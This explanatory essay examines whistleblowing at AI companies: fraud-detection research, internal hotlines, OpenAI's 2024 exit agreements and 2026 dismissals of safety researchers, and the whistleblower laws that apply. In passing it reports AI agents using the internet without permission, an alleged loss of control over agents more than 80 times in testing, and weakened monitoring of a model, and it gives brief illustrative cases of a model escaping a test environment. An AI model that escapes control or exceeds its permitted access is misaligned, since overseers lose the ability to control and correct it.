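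In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 27 cases, or roughly 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, auditors for about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%. Employees have an advantage because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, while investors have to look for it.

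Of the 27 employees who spoke out, ten hid their names. Fourteen of the other 17 lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. The paper's introduction describes this as what the employees alleged, so some employers may dispute it. Because the group is small, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 96%. The typical consequences of speaking out could be even worse, since the employees who expected the harshest treatment presumably kept quiet. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way.

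The study covers only frauds that became public, not those that nobody caught or that a company corrected early, so 17% is not the share of all wrongdoing that employees report. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the case would count under the press, which lowers the employees' figure.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. A person who reports a company for defrauding the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for regulation and layers of management. The rewards did not seem to attract false claims, since frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. By contrast, they found no sign that the whistleblower protections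 in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, although they had only about two years of data from after the law passed.

An employee who warns that an AI model is dangerous will rarely qualify for this kind of reward, because the danger does not usually involve cheating the government. Speaking up may still change what a company does. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) found that companies facing whistleblower allegations misreported less than comparable companies for at least two years afterwards.

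### Why many reports can be a good sign

Employees can also report problems internally, and listed US companies have had to provide a channel for this since 2002. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 listed companies. Over half concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the channels.

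Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the two researchers, gave figures before the study was published. Companies whose use of their internal reporting systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Their employees did not seem to report more to regulators.

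The number of reports at a company depends on how many problems it has and what share of them people report. Suppose company A has 200 problems and its staff report 10% of them, while company B has 100 problems and its staff report 60%. Company A's managers see 20 reports and company B's see 60, although company A has twice as many problems. That leaves 180 problems unreported at company A and 40 at company B.

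Some executives nevertheless aim for zero reports, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, an article about the same research. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees the channel exists. The drop in reports to Boeing's Speak Up channel in 2023 could likewise have meant that workers had given up rather than that the factories had improved.

The study shows a correlation that good management could explain, since a well-run company may both encourage its staff to report problems and give people fewer reasons to sue. In the same data, the companies that used their reporting systems most were older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance tended to use them less. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells such systems. An average across companies is also little help in interpreting a sudden rise in reports at one of them, which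 may well mean something has gone wrong.

Very few of the two million reports can have concerned anything like a dangerous AI model, but the basic arithmetic applies to any kind of problem, so a director of an AI company should not be reassured by a hotline that receives few reports. Reports help only if somebody acts on them. The two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring before the July 2026 attack had emailed top executives directly, and by their account no extra security followed.

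### The 2024 exit agreements

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, would have had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company to be sure of keeping nearly $2 million in shares. He refused, although he could not have known that OpenAI would later back down. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company did so when the press covered the story, and that the law would have given him little protection.

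The shares had already vested, meaning he had earned them. Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI's agreement put pay he had already earned at risk. The agreement also included a promise not to disparage the company. A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, but this promise ruled out criticism even if it revealed no secrets, and it is hard to see how that could help protect a model from theft.

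Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 people who signed the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories objected to confidentiality agreements and, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover dangers that were still legal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. If those routes failed, they wanted to be able to go public without retaliation.

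Publicity worked in 2024 partly because the practice was easy to explain and hard to defend. OpenAI's reversal mainly covered what people could say after leaving. It did not settle how much current staff could tell outsiders about unreleased models, and that question came up again when OpenAI began to let outside investigators in.

### Three dismissals in 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. Wang was a programme manager. According to the letter the three later wrote, she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and the July open letter from AI employees adopted the term.

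*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR report what each of them said about the reasons.

| | What OpenAI gave as the reason, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
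| Wang | Gaining access to an executive's email | She had received the access for recruiting work, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it |

Korbak added that OpenAI put nothing in writing. He said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.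 It did not publicly say what they had done.

The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to stay open to outside evaluators. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to restrict METR.

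OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations and still planned to bring in outside evaluators. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, that at least one of them had the job of talking to METR, and that Wang at some point had access to an executive's inbox. They also agree, at least in public, about what OpenAI should do next. They disagree about whether the three broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them.

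Whether Korbak broke the rules and whether OpenAI retaliated against him are separate questions. A person whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something without permission, so Korbak's description of his job does not prove that he followed the rules. But a company can dismiss a critic for a real breach that it would have overlooked in anyone else. If OpenAI did this, its statement would be accurate, but the dismissal would still be retaliation.

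### What evidence would decide it

The public statements hardly help establish whether OpenAI was honestly enforcing its rules or punishing critics. A company punishing critics might say little, but so might one enforcing its rules, to protect the information and avoid a lawsuit. Most guilty employees would deny the charge, just as innocent ones would.

Several kinds of record would be much more informative:

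- OpenAI's written instructions to Korbak and its terms with METR would show what he was free to share. His messages to METR would show whether he went further.
- OpenAI's disciplinary files would show how it treated other people who broke the same rules. If it usually gave them a warning, the dismissals would look much more like retaliation.
- The start date of the investigation, and the reason for it, would show whether it followed a suspected leak or an awkward objection from one of the three.
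- The IT department should have a record of Wang's request, and the email system may show whether she opened the inbox after she no longer needed it.

A leak inquiry might explain why OpenAI gave three different reasons for dismissing three colleagues at once. If investigators searched the accounts of everyone who knew about a sensitive subject, they could have found unrelated breaches. This is a guess, and it would not clear OpenAI entirely. People who work on safety and talk to evaluators would come under suspicion more often than other staff, so investigators would tend to find more of their breaches.

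OpenAI could have given the three more detail without revealing secrets to the public, because the three already knew what they had shared. If Korbak's account is right, the company didn't do this, which counts somewhat against it. Wang's case is harder to connect with her views on safety, since reading an executive's email without permission would be a serious matter at any employer. But she says she tried to give up the access, and a record of her request would make dismissal look harsh.

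Few outsiders could get these records. METR has its own copies of whatever Korbak sent it but declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask for the investigation file, and a court could order the company to produce it if one of the three sued.

The same difficulty had already arisen in January, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that co-workers draw their own conclusions.

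The dismissals can discourage colleagues from talking, whoever is right. If the three broke a clear rule but OpenAI's remaining staff don't know which one, they can't tell how to avoid breaking it, so the safest course for anyone who works with evaluators is to say less. A false accusation against the company could have the same effect, since the three told their former colleagues that they might be next.

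### One policy for security and silence

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. Thieves want their model weights, rivals want their training methods, and attackers could use details of any weakness in their defences. A rule that staff may share non-public information only through approved channels helps protect against all of these, but it also lets the company decide which failures outsiders hear about. The same information can be both risky to disclose and evidence of a failure, as some invented cases show.

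| What an employee might tell an outside evaluator | Why the company might restrict it | What the restriction could also hide |
|---|---|---|
| How a model could escape from a test environment | An attacker, or another model, could use the same route | The company knew about the gap and kept testing |
| Which tests the monitoring software leaves out | Someone could exploit the gap | The company's public claims about monitoring are too strong |
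| How the company trained a new model | A rival could copy the method | The method makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor |

An outsider can't judge such a policy by its wording alone. One useful test is whether it also forbids criticism that contains no secrets, as OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements did. The company's 2026 policy, as it describes it, covers the handling of information, so it is more plausibly about security. Much still depends on whether OpenAI enforces the policy as strictly when employees share flattering information as when they share bad news.

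The risk of sharing information also depends on who receives it. METR had accepted OpenAI's right to remove non-public material from its published report, so telling METR something was much less risky than telling a newspaper. It still carried some risk, because an evaluator can be careless or have its files stolen. A company with thousands of employees also can't let each of them decide what to send.

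A fairer policy would list in advance what staff may share with evaluators and give staff a quick way to ask about anything else. If a request were refused, they could appeal to someone other than the managers concerned. At OpenAI, that could be the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair does not help run the business. This would protect the company's secrets while making it harder for managers to use confidentiality to hide mistakes.

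Regulators have also had trouble getting information from OpenAI, according to California's attorney general. The state sued the company in November 2026 over the July attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if a state with subpoena powers struggles to learn what happened, evaluators who come by invitation will depend even more on employees who can speak freely.

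### Coxon's public resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there and published his warning on X. He did not try to change the company from within or through an evaluator. The passages that journalists quoted contain no technical secrets.

Members of Congress responded within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of them, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at AI companies.

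The effect on legislation is harder to measure. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on an AI safety bill, and that people who knew about their talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had already been working on the legislation "for quite a while". So Coxon cannot have started the bill, though he may have sped it up or won it more support. A week after Coxon's warning, the draft included a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

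Leaders of the House of Representatives showed no such urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and its Speaker planned a vote on a narrower bill about data centres. By early December Congress had not passed a law to regulate frontier AI.

It is also unclear why this resignation had so much more effect than others. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February, some with dramatic public farewells. Coxon's resignation may have had more effect because he spoke after the Hugging Face attack, when the danger seemed less theoretical, because several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, or because his wording was unusually blunt.

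A resignation like Coxon's avoids several of the problems the OpenAI researchers faced. The employer can no longer dismiss the person, and has little to complain about if the warning reveals no secrets. The public can also weigh what the person gave up. But someone who has left can't watch what the company does next, and a general warning gives sceptics little to check. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Specific evidence might have persuaded that lawmaker, but confidentiality policies cover that kind of evidence.

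### What the law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and other federal laws protect private-sector workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only people who report a violation of the law, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception.

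These laws rely on legislators having already banned the dangerous conduct. A Boeing worker who reported a false inspection record could point to a broken rule, but an AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to train may have none to point to, because few laws limit how dangerous a model can be.

Under some laws, protection also depends on whom the employee tells. In *Digital Realty v. Somers*, the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 does not protect employees from retaliation if they report securities violations only inside their company. Someone who sensibly tells a manager first can therefore lose the Act's protection. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2025) accept the court's reading of the statute but argue that such employees should be protected.

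California's SB 53, written for AI companies, goes further than most state laws. It protects staff who reasonably believe that a developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Act also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a departure from the framework can be protected without proving that a catastrophe was likely.

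The Act's protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovered a serious problem by chance might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted.

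A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection to people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and courts have not required them to show an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but still considered it incomplete in August 2026, when it had not become law.

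Other federal proposals could weaken existing whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden them. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survived would depend on the final wording.

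The European Union's general whistleblower directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, as U4, an anti-corruption research centre, explains. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has its own channel for anonymous reports. The directive applies only to breaches of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger can be a breach.

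| | Who can qualify? | What must they reasonably believe? | Whom can they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most US state laws | Employees generally | Someone has broken the law | Usually an authority, and in some states a manager |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | The developer has broken the Act or poses a catastrophic danger | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over them or over the problem |
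| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | There is a substantial and specific danger, or someone has broken the law | People inside the company and the government |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors | Someone has broken EU law in an area the directive covers | The company, an authority and, in some circumstances, the public |

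### How these laws apply to OpenAI

METR, a private nonprofit with no authority over OpenAI's staff, is not on SB 53's list of people whom employees can tell. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni purely for what they told METR, SB 53 would probably not protect them, even if they had described a catastrophic danger. The federal bill might not help either, unless a court treated an outside evaluator as a proper recipient of such reports. Companies and the White House now want these evaluators to play a central part in AI safety, but the law does not yet clearly protect employees who report to them.

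The three would have a stronger claim if they had raised a danger with a manager before OpenAI dismissed them. Suppose Balesni had warned a superior that people were losing the ability to monitor Astra, and had good reason to think this could lead to a catastrophe. SB 53 would protect that warning. He would have to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. The public accounts do not establish that any of the three made such a report before being dismissed, and their open letter doesn't count as one because they wrote it afterward.

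Based on what is publicly known, Wang's position is weaker. A programme manager on a safety team may or may not count as someone who manages the risk of critical incidents. Having access to an executive's email is not a disclosure of danger, so she would need to show that OpenAI used that access as an excuse to punish her for something the Act protects.

Kokotajlo and Coxon wanted to warn the public, but SB 53 does not protect public warnings. The EU directive sometimes does, for instance when a breach may pose an imminent danger to the public, but it would probably be of little use to someone employed in California. Neither man could have relied on the law to keep both his job and his freedom to speak publicly.

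The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives before the July attack are closer to the employees California's lawmakers meant to protect. If their work included managing the risk of critical incidents and they feared a catastrophe, SB 53 would have protected them from dismissal, but it would not have required the executives to act on their warning. The Act does require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, which could bring a warning to people who had not already dismissed it. But OpenAI's staff first saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, and the main attack began on 11 July, so a quarterly report could have reached the board too late.
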